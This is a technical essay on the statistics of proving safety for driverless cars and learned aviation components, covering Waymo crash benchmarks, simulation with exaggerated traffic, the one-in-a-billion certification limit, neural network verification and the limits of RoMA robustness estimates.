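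In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, published an outside check on the less severe outcomes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 64 crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers had. The range for that reduction, allowing only for sampling error, is 59 to 75 percent.

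The results varied widely by city, with 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 percent higher, but Waymo had only begun limited service there in 2024 and the sample was small. For injury crashes the institute found an 81 percent reduction, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, so much of the apparent gap between the two headline results comes from the institute including minor collisions.

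The data now support the claim that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than the average human driver on the surface streets of these cities. They don't yet support a claim about deaths. They also don't cover other companies because, as IIHS points out, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

### Building the human benchmark

The 1,024 in the table is an estimate that depends on several choices. Waymo takes police-reported crashes and vehicle mileage from state records for the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most and adjusts the injury figure for unreported crashes.

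A comparison between driverless cars and human drivers depends most on where the humans drive. The human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are close, at 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo's San Francisco cars have 90 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than San Francisco drivers, but only 66 percent fewer than Phoenix drivers. Human crash rates also vary within a city, though less. When Waymo moved from early testing to commercial service across San Francisco, its driving shifted to busier districts, and Scanlon and colleagues report that the human crash rate for its mix of streets rose to over 30 percent above the county average.

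Federal researchers estimate that people fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Waymo scales the benchmark up accordingly. Without that step, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction from 82 to 74 percent. The correction is reasonable, but it applies a national average to particular cities, and Waymo says its uncertainty is hard to quantify. The intervals in the table do not include that uncertainty. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes its cars look worse in those two comparisons.

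Waymo's crash rate should be compared with a benchmark of crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. Waymo's fleet corresponds to one of those drivers. US police reports average about 1.8 vehicles per crash, so dividing the benchmark by 1.8 would make it appear that Waymo has only about 68 percent fewer injury crashes.

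The benchmark also depends on which vehicles it includes. Kalra and Paddock note that motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, so leaving them out lowers the human death rate and raises the mileage needed to show that driverless cars beat it. The age of human-driven cars explains very little of the reduction in injury claims. In an insurance study over 25 million miles cited by Waymo, the reduction went from 92 to 90 percent when robotaxis were compared with recent models.

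The comparison does not correct for some differences between the two fleets. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the public mileage data are yearly averages, so nobody can match the fleets by hour. None of the five cities has much snow.

### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that the average driver sets a low bar, because the human record includes people who were drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend wants to know how the robotaxi compares with the friend. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. The objection and the reply both seem fair to me. But even if half of the 58 expected serious crashes involved impaired or inattentive drivers, and one removed those crashes while keeping all the miles, Waymo's three would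 still be 90 percent fewer than the remaining 29.

A second concern is that a robotaxi often has nobody in it to be injured, so the same collision counts as less severe. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) measured this effect in the federal crash reports on automated vehicles. About 52 percent of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among crashes above a fixed severity threshold, someone was injured in 14 percent of those with an empty automated vehicle, 44 percent with an occupied one, and 66 percent of those between human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the difference in severity between automated and human crashes.

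Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag are down by the same 82 percent. This supports the overall conclusion well. It also suggests that the airbag figure is a better measure of how the cars drive than the injury figure, which measures what happens to people.

The data also come largely from Waymo. Federal rules require the company to report crashes but not mileage, so both its own comparison and the insurance institute's depend on mileage that Waymo volunteers. Waymo publishes the crash identifiers and mileage, so outsiders can redo the calculation, but the descriptions of the crashes are harder to check. The institute's researchers had to judge from the reports which incidents a reasonable person would have told the police about, and they kept only 22 percent of the 736 incidents.

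Jang had a language model apply a written version of that test to a comparable set of crashes, and it judged about 27 percent reportable. If Waymo's count of 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, the institute's 68 percent reduction would become about 60 percent. The model also judged nearly half of the crashes in which the operator had named a police agency to be unreportable, almost always because the operator's narrative didn't mention the police. So a method that relies on the narratives probably misses some reportable crashes, but it would have to miss more than two-thirds of them to eliminate the reduction.

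Another worry is that cautious cars cause other people to crash by braking or stopping unexpectedly. Waymo counts every crash in which its car was struck, regardless of fault, so its totals include those collisions. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, 96 percent fewer than the expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48 percent fewer than the expected 169. Front-to-rear collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Jang found that in the more serious front-to-rear collisions across all operators, the automated vehicle was usually the one hit from behind. Neither finding shows whether the automated vehicle's braking contributed.

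### Old miles and new software

RAND's calculation assumed a constant failure rate. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini defended RAND's conclusion in a mailing-list exchange that Jones (2025) reproduced in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, but he described its premise as "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". In a robotaxi service, both the system and the way it is used change.

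Waymo updates its software regularly and pools the results of all versions. It correctly argues that splitting the miles would leave too few for each version, but the pooled figure changes very slowly after a bad release. Suppose a new version drove 10 million miles before being withdrawn and had airbag crashes as often as human drivers do. It would have about 16 such crashes, compared with three for the old software. The pooled reduction would only fall from 82 to 79 percent.

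Looking at data from the new version alone helps detect a failure that large, but not smaller ones. A release that doubled the rate of airbag-deployment crashes would have about six in those 10 million miles. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would need at least seven to raise an alarm, so it would miss the change more than half the time. Ten million miles provide almost no useful evidence about serious injuries. An analyst can use evidence from earlier versions, but only with an argument that the new one is no worse.

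Insurers face this problem when they price driverless-car liability. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each software release as a sudden change in the insured risk. Over 90 percent of the sample's roughly 116 million Waymo miles came from three metropolitan areas. To estimate a city's crash rate, Jang's model gave that city's own record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46 and gave the remaining weight to the wider portfolio.

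Driverless cars have almost no safety record when they start in a new city. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15 percent of the time. The same 100 percent reduction in Los Angeles is much stronger evidence, because human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the distance Waymo drove there.

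The problem is clearest on freeways. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven too few freeway miles to analyse. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued its city service (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026).

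The 82 percent figure could not have predicted this because it included no freeway driving. According to Waymo, the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't have changed the figure even if it had included freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports that the company had issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which still had no fix. When a recall changes the software, the earlier miles describe the version with the defect.

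The old miles still have value as evidence. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, found 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, with an interval from 87 to 99 percent. After nearly five times the distance and many software changes, the figure is still 96 percent. This is decent evidence that Waymo's way of developing and releasing software has worked on city streets. It is weaker evidence about the next release, and little evidence about roads of a kind the cars have hardly driven.

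### Making dangerous encounters frequent

If each version needs its own evidence, somebody has to produce it in days instead of years. Simulation helps, but realistic simulated traffic is also mostly uneventful. Importance sampling addresses this by simulating dangerous encounters much more often than they really occur, then correcting the results for the difference.

Let O(x) be the probability of a traffic episode x in normal driving, and q(x) its probability in the exaggerated traffic. The crash probability is

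p = Σ O(x) · 1[crash in x] = Σ q(x) · (O(x)/q(x)) · 1[crash in x]

The second form averages over the exaggerated traffic and weights each crash by O(x)/q(x). Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and the car under test crashes in one of every 50 such cut-ins, so its crash probability is 1 in 5 million per trip. A simulator that includes the cut-in on half of its trips will produce about 100 crashes in 10,000 trips. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00002/10,000, again 1 in 5 million. Without the exaggeration, 100 crashes would take 500 million trips.

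Real traffic has many cars making many decisions, so it is difficult to choose which decisions to make more dangerous in a simulation. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to choose when to make a dangerous move. They used only the moments when a crash was possible, because the rest of the driving added noise that obscured the useful training signal. On a simulated 400-metre stretch of highway, the test vehicle crashed about once in 6 million runs in normal traffic and about once in 310 among the trained, adversarial cars. To estimate the crash rate with equal precision, the team needed 190 million runs in normal traffic but only 91,000 in adversarial traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

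The saving is smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency might suggest, because the crashes have unequal weights. Roughly 290 weighted crashes in the adversarial traffic carried about as much information as 30 ordinary ones. The method can also fail without any obvious sign. When the team let the simulated cars learn from data generated by their own current strategy, crashes became more frequent during training, but the reweighted estimate was too low. Traffic that specialises in some kinds of crash may hardly ever produce others, and reweighting cannot account for crashes missing from the sample.

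Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles, has built a testing programme on this method. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the simulator picks the most dangerous nearby vehicle at each moment. It scores each manoeuvre by multiplying how often people make it by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash, and then makes the high-scoring manoeuvres more likely. The weight of an episode is the product of the weights at each step.

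In October 2026 the group published results for Autoware, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They ran about 3,500 simulated laps of the Mcity streets and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times the human rate. The same estimate had already appeared in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The test also found a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout when an entering vehicle encroached slightly from a particular relative position. Autoware's developers fixed it.

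Autoware is an easy test of the statistics because it crashes often. At 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, ordinary simulation would produce 96 crashes in about 32,000 miles, enough to estimate the rate to within 20 percent. The exaggeration is necessary for cars that crash about as rarely as people do, and the result then depends heavily on the simulator.

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the result of running the same simulator without exaggeration. For the estimate to match real roads, the simulator must get the frequency of rare manoeuvres right, because the weights include that frequency. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common as O(x) implies, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be a third of the true rate, and more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Other drivers in the simulator must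 also react to a driverless car as they would in real life, and the car's sensors must detect what they would on a real street.

The Mcity simulator only partly meets these conditions. Its simulated drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and the group adjusted how often they do so until the crashes resembled real ones. The simulated human crash rate was 2.93 per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement is reassuring, but it results partly from the adjustment, and it covers only human drivers among other human drivers. For Autoware, the group bypassed perception and gave the software the true positions of all other vehicles, so the estimate of 3.01 excludes crashes caused by the car failing to detect something.

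Road miles can test some of these assumptions. A company could simulate a version of its driving system that has already driven tens of millions of miles, and compare the predicted numbers of airbag and rear-end crashes with the real ones. If they agreed, the company would have some reason to trust the simulator's estimate for the next version on the same streets. It would have much less reason to trust estimates for freeways or for deaths, because there is still too little road data to check them.

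## A learned component in an aircraft and the one-in-a-billion requirement

If American drivers average 30 miles an hour, about three people die on the roads for every 10 million hours of driving. Airliner designers work to a limit roughly 300 times lower. Any system failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean less than one occurrence per billion flight hours.

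The number comes from a budget. According to AMC 25.1309, the European guidance on the rule, airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents started in the aircraft's own systems. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed all the systems together one serious accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and gave each an equal share:

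10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply the one-in-a-billion limit to a fleet. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, the chance that at least one of them suffers a particular failure exactly at the limit is about 10 percent. With 100 different possible failures like this, the fleet would lose about ten aircraft, so the limit doesn't seem excessively strict.

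### Three billion hours without a failure

The zero-failure formula requires about 3 billion flight hours to show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour with 95 percent confidence. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years, and any change to the software would restart the count. In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the obvious ways to avoid such long testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

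Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system has few inputs to process. A flight-control system handles at least ten inputs a second, so it has at least 360,000 chances to fail in a 10-hour flight. To keep the probability of a failure during the flight below one in a billion, the failure probability per input has to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. At a tenth of a second per test, a system exactly at that limit would take over a million years of testing, on average, to fail once. For a system that receives one input a day, the same calculation gives 16 months.

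Another idea is to fix each fault as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control limit after 23 repairs, but the last of those 23 faults would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio had risen to 70.

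They also asked how much confidence a long run without failure justifies. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, and a 50% chance of surviving a billion more would require a billion failure-free hours already flown. In their example of a 1,000-hour test and a target of a million hours, an observer who concluded that the system met the target would practically have had to believe so before the test began.

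Both papers allow that software might be this reliable, but nobody could know it from testing until the software had flown for a very long time.

### Approval by development process

Regulators dealt with this by leaving software out of the calculation. As Littlewood and Strigini note, the one-in-a-billion figure excluded software faults, and DO-178, the standard for airborne software, sets no failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the current version of the standard on models that predict software reliability: "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

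DO-178C instead governs how developers work. It assigns software a level from A to E based on the worst effect a failure could have, and level A has 71 objectives. Developers write down what the software must do, break this into more detailed requirements, trace every piece of code back to one of them, and test each requirement. They also measure whether the tests exercised every decision in the code.

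Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed. A development method's good record doesn't provide that assurance either. If a method has succeeded in all n projects where it was used, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. Even so, the process lets the certifier make a definite check of whether the code does what the requirements call for.

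A neural network breaks this chain near the top. A developer can require a runway detector to find runways, but can't refine that into requirements on individual weights. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) writes that the behaviour of such systems may be difficult to describe fully by breaking down requirements. Tracing the code is easy but pointless, because the code multiplies and adds numbers in the same way whatever the network has learned. For the same reason, a handful of images can exercise nearly all of the code. Researchers have proposed counting the neurons that a test activates instead, but Bensalem and colleagues report that this count correlates only weakly with finding faults.

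### What the ACAS Xu proofs covered

One learned aviation component, built for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, came with something close to a specification. The system's designers had used optimisation to compute the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for the intended hardware. They tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes.

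Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. It has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, or 300 in all. Because the inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can state a requirement such as "if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, do not advise clear of conflict".

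Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved a requirement of this kind for 42 of the networks in just under eight hours of computing. A requirement about distant, slow aircraft took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and their tool ran out of time on the other four. The tool also found an input on which a network violated another requirement.

Verification is difficult because there are so many cases. Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). For any fixed combination of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function, which a solver can check exactly. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex rules out most of them without checking each one, and later tools answer most of the same questions within minutes. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, and every known exact method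 can take exponentially longer as networks grow. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues estimated that approximate methods could handle about 10,000 hidden neurons, when networks in practical use had millions.

Faster solvers wouldn't help much with a network that finds runways in images, because it has no such requirements to prove. Proofs about image networks usually show that the network's answer stays the same under small changes to one particular image. Even for ACAS Xu, the proofs concern single pieces of advice. Whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on the sequence of advice, on how each aircraft responds, and on errors in the measured distance and speed.

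### Starting from a prior belief

If neither testing nor proof is enough alone, engineers can try to combine testing with other reasons for confidence. Littlewood, Strigini and others at City, University of London later developed conservative Bayesian inference for this purpose. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution over failure rates, which an engineer can rarely justify. The conservative version requires only one modest claim about the failure rate and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it.

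Say the engineers are 90 percent confident, from the design and its review, that a component has no dangerous faults at all. They have no opinion about the failure rate in the remaining 10 percent of cases, so call it q. After n clean hours, the probability of a failure in the next hour is

0.1 · q · e^(−nq) / (0.9 + 0.1 · e^(−nq))

The worst value of q is close to 1/n, which gives a probability of about 0.039/n. If q were much larger, the component would almost certainly have failed already, and if it were much smaller, failures would be very rare. A million hours without a failure therefore support a claim of 4 in 100 million, and a claim of one in a billion takes 39 million hours.

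| Prior confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Clean hours needed for one in a billion |
|---|---|
| 50% | 280 million |
| 90% | 39 million |
| 99% | 3.7 million |
| 99.9% | 370,000 |

These figures are for the probability of failure in the next hour, averaged over the engineers' uncertainty. That is a weaker claim than 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below the limit, which explains part of the reduction from 3 billion test hours. The rest comes from the prior. If the engineers claim a prior probability of 90 percent but the evidence justifies only 50 percent, the probability of failure in the next hour is about seven times the limit after 39 million hours without a failure. The test is unlikely to expose the mistake, since a component with ten times the permitted failure rate would have about a two-in-three chance of running that long without failing.

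For a learned component, the starting belief is also hard to defend. Bensalem and colleagues point out that safety engineers speak of "possible perfection" in conventional software, but failures of machine learning models are too easy to find for perfection to be plausible. An engineer might instead start out 90 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10 million hours. But that belief is consistent with a rate of exactly 1 in 10 million hours, so no amount of failure-free flight can bring the conservative estimate below that rate.

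### Proving most of the inputs and sampling the rest

Proof can reduce the amount of testing without relying on anyone's belief. Suppose a proof rules out failures everywhere except in a region that the system enters with probability w. If the system fails with probability r inside that region, its overall failure probability is w · r. If n cases sampled from the region produce no failures, then r ≤ 3/n, so the overall failure probability is at most 3w/n. Ray and Thakkar use this to calculate how many test runs are needed for a failure probability of one in a billion. The number falls from 3 billion to 3 million when w is 1 in 1,000, and to 3,000 when w is 1 in a million.

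A collision-avoidance network would be a good candidate for combining proofs with simulation. In an invented example, if an aircraft has a dangerous encounter once in 1,000 flight hours, a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours allows the network to fail in one encounter in a million. If proofs covered 99 percent of encounters, 30,000 failure-free simulated encounters from the remaining 1 percent would be enough, compared with 3 million without the proofs.

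This limit, like the crash estimates from exaggerated traffic, depends on the accuracy of the assumed operational distribution. If aircraft enter the unproved region ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the true limit is ten times higher. Ray and Thakkar leave uncertainty about the distribution to future work.

Their billion-run example is a calculation, and they tested the tool on ordinary programs, not neural networks. On 126 benchmark programs with an assumed distribution of inputs, the tool found the exact failure probability for 59. Plain sampling did better on 62, often because failures were so rare that sampling already gave a narrow interval. For image networks, the saving would currently be close to zero, because proofs about small changes to particular images cover almost none of the images a camera will take, so w stays close to 1.

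### A monitor for the component's errors

The third approach is to design the aircraft so that the component's errors do no harm. Littlewood and Strigini mention that British nuclear guidance never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands, so plant designers had to add separate safety mechanisms. In aviation, a monitor can compare a network's output with a simple rule. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017) gives the example of keeping aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically and 5 nautical miles apart horizontally. A program that enforces such a rule has clear requirements, so developers can get it approved in the conventional way.

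The probability of an uncaught error is the probability that the network errs multiplied by the probability that the monitor misses the error. If the network errs once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 error in 100,000, an uncaught error occurs once in a billion hours. But testing the monitor's miss rate directly would take about 300,000 network errors with no miss, which would take 3 billion hours to collect. Engineers can produce errors artificially, but then they have to argue that these resemble real ones. The approach works best when the monitor is simple enough for proof or conventional approval to replace that test.

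There may be no simple rule for checking the answers of a network that interprets images, so Bensalem and colleagues suggest a monitor that learns from examples. It records the network's internal features for many inputs, groups similar features, and draws a box around each group. The monitor accepts the network's answer if a new input's features fall in a box that represents correct behaviour, and rejects it if they fall in one that represents errors.

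They propose two guarantees for this monitor. One limits the error rate inside each box, and the other concerns how often future inputs fall inside any box. The first requires a lot of data when there are many boxes. For 95 percent confidence that 100 boxes all have error rates below 1 in 1,000, each box needs about 7,600 fresh examples without an error, or 760,000 in total. An input outside every box should trigger a warning. Because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, the crew or another system must then be able to take over, and frequent warnings become a hazard themselves.

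### From component guarantees to a system guarantee

Bensalem and colleagues place the monitor within a two-step method. One step analyses and tests the whole system, including how its parts interact, and the other examines the learned component in detail. The limit on the component's errors must then carry over to the system. They leave the formula for combining the monitor's two guarantees to future work, but the union bound is a simple and very general rule for parts that must all work. The probability that at least one part fails is at most the sum of the parts' individual failure probabilities.

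A landing aid might use a network to find the runway in a camera image, a program to compute the aircraft's position from it, and an autopilot to follow the result. If the network fails on at most 10 landings in 10,000, and the other two parts on at most 1 each, the whole system fails on at most 12. This holds however the failures are related, because failures that coincide only make the total smaller. The chances that each limit is wrong can be added in the same way, which is called the Bonferroni correction. For 95 percent confidence in all three limits together, each needs about 98.3 percent, which raises the number of failure-free test cases needed per part by about a third.

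Each part's guarantee must also apply to the inputs that part actually receives. If engineers tested the position program with exact runway outlines, its guarantee doesn't cover the slightly wrong outlines that the network produces. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents built on language models, requires each layer's guarantee to include what the next layer assumes.

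When failure probabilities add, a system can be no more reliable than its worst part. To get from moderately reliable parts to a failure probability of one in a billion, designers need backups, so that the system fails only when several parts fail together. Multiplying the parts' failure probabilities gives the probability of this only if the parts fail independently. In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions of a program run once a second and vote, and each fails on one run in a million. The probability that the system fails in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as 1 in 100 if they don't.

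Independence often fails because some inputs are hard for everyone. Imagine two networks, from separate teams, that each miss 1 in 1,000 approaching aircraft. Multiplying gives one joint miss in a million. But if all the misses occur in haze, which affects 1 percent of encounters, each network misses 1 in 10 aircraft there, and both miss the same aircraft in

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

encounters. That is 100 times more often than multiplication predicts, even though the two networks fail independently of each other within the haze. Littlewood and Strigini cite this variation in difficulty as one reason why separately written programs fail together. Networks trained on overlapping data probably have the same problem to a greater degree.

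Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The experiment could detect this dependence only because the versions were fairly unreliable, failing on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average. With more reliable versions, it would go unnoticed. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure. The engineers could then conclude that the versions are independent and claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

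### Aviation rules in late 2026

European rules for machine learning in aviation are still at the proposal stage. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or team with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the framework to the rules of each aviation domain. In June 2026, EASA opened a consultation on a third version of its technical guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

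Industry is writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to accompany the rules. It covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. At a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) meeting in August 2025, the two bodies responsible, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE has scheduled supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement learning for June 2027. The FAA's 2024 Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance distinguishes systems that are fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and favours an incremental approach that starts with lower-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan of work and contains no numerical test for approving a network.

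According to EASA's conference paper, applicants should show that their data represent the declared operating conditions, that the model generalises and is robust, and that somebody will monitor its performance in service. The paper gives no sample size or confidence level. In its 2024 guidance, EASA does ask for quantified guarantees of generalisation, but bounds computed from training data are far too loose for this purpose, so in practice the guarantees would have to be based on held-out cases.

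Such a test can support a limit of a few failures in a million cases, which could be enough for a component that advises a pilot who has time to check the advice. EASA wants more evidence as the safety risk and people's reliance on the system increase. For software tools that aviation organisations use, it suggests that a tool may not need separate approval if its output is fully and independently checked. It also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself, since people may trust a system's output too much. A pilot who nearly always accepts the advice will miss many of its errors, so the probability that the pilot misses an error also needs evidence.

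## An automatic braking network tested under disturbed inputs

Aviation regulators first set the one-in-a-billion limit, then left engineers to find evidence that a system meets it. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes the same order for AI regulation. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and an input domain, the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer would then use two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate how often the system fails within that domain. The system would pass if the estimate were no higher than the acceptable probability. Both tools are black-box tests, so an outside body could repeat the check without seeing the network's weights.

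Their example is automatic emergency braking, in which a network has to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image. They borrow the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour and divide it among three disturbances: glare from the sun or headlights, scratches on the lens, and thermal noise from an ageing sensor. Each disturbance i has a weight ωᵢ for how often the car meets it, and the weighted failure probabilities have to satisfy

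Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | disturbance i) ≤ 10⁻⁹

Thermal noise has a weight of 1 because it is always present. Levy and Perl give no figures for the other two. If glare affects 1 percent of driving and gets half the budget, the network is allowed a failure probability of up to 5 × 10⁻⁸ under glare.

The case study has no results. Levy and Perl name no network or data set, don't say how strong the glare or scratches should be, and report no sample size or measured failure rate. They call it a structured proof of concept and leave certifying a real system to future work. The evidence that the scheme could work therefore has to come from earlier papers on the two tools.

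The limit also has to be converted before testing, because it applies to an hour of driving, while RoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image. A camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If every network error counted as a failure, the probability of an error per image would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁴. If the car fails to brake only when the network misses the pedestrian in many successive images, a much higher error rate might be acceptable, but that depends on how errors in successive images are related, which RoMA doesn't measure.

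### Reading a rare failure off a fitted curve

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) is designed to estimate failure probabilities that are too small to find by counting. It typically makes 1,000 copies of one image, changing every pixel value by a random amount no larger than a chosen ε. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence score for any wrong class. A copy counts as a failure if that score exceeds a threshold, which Levy and Katz set at 60 percent.

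RoMA then checks whether the recorded scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson-Darling test, which is sensitive to the tails. If they don't, it applies the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score x by (x^λ − 1)/λ, or by ln x when λ is zero, with λ chosen to make the result as close to normal as possible. It tests the transformed scores again and reports failure if they still don't fit. Otherwise it calculates the scores' mean and standard deviation and uses them to compute the proportion of the fitted normal distribution that lies beyond the threshold.

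In one of Levy and Katz's examples, 10,000 disturbed copies of an input gave wrong-class scores with a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is (0.6 − 0.499)/0.059 ≈ 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and about 4 percent of a normal distribution lies above that. In another example, the scores fitted a normal distribution only after they were transformed. The threshold was then 3.71 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000.

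The 60 percent threshold makes sense for a system that can warn its operator when its confidence is low, which is the situation Levy and Katz had in mind. It suits emergency braking poorly, because the driver has no time to respond to a warning. A network that is 55 percent confident that a blocked road is clear won't brake, yet RoMA wouldn't count this as a failure.

Without the transformation, fewer than 13 percent of 10,000 test images gave normally distributed scores. Even with it, RoMA returned no result in about 18 percent of runs in one experiment and 10 percent in another.

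A more serious problem is that the normality test can't check the upper tail of the distribution, which determines the estimated probability. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is usually only a little over three above it, so RoMA has to extrapolate the rest. Suppose the scores look normal, except that 1 disturbance in 100,000 triggers a separate fault that produces a confident wrong answer. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 99 percent chance of containing no such case. RoMA could then report one in a billion when the true figure is 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times higher.

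Levy and Katz argue that the Anderson-Darling test guarantees the soundness of their scores, but the test can only reject the normal curve, not establish it. Even if the curve were exactly right, its mean and standard deviation would still be estimates, and RoMA does not account for the uncertainty in them. With 1,000 copies and an estimated failure probability of one in a billion, the 95 percent upper limit would be about 4 in a billion.

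### The comparison with exact counting

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with an exact method that divides the input space into smaller and smaller regions until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The exact method finished within 24 hours on six small artificial networks.

| Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% |
| 20.88% | 20.76% |
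| 50.33% | 50.48% |
| 55.44% | 54.44% |
| 68.20% | 67.94% |
| 95.35% | 95.41% |

No estimate is off by more than one percentage point, but one percentage point is ten million times Levy and Perl's limit for the braking system. They nonetheless take the result as confirmation that the method is accurate enough for "mission-critical domains". All six networks fail so often that their failure rates can be measured without a fitted curve. Counting failures among 10,000 random inputs would typically give an estimate within about half a percentage point.

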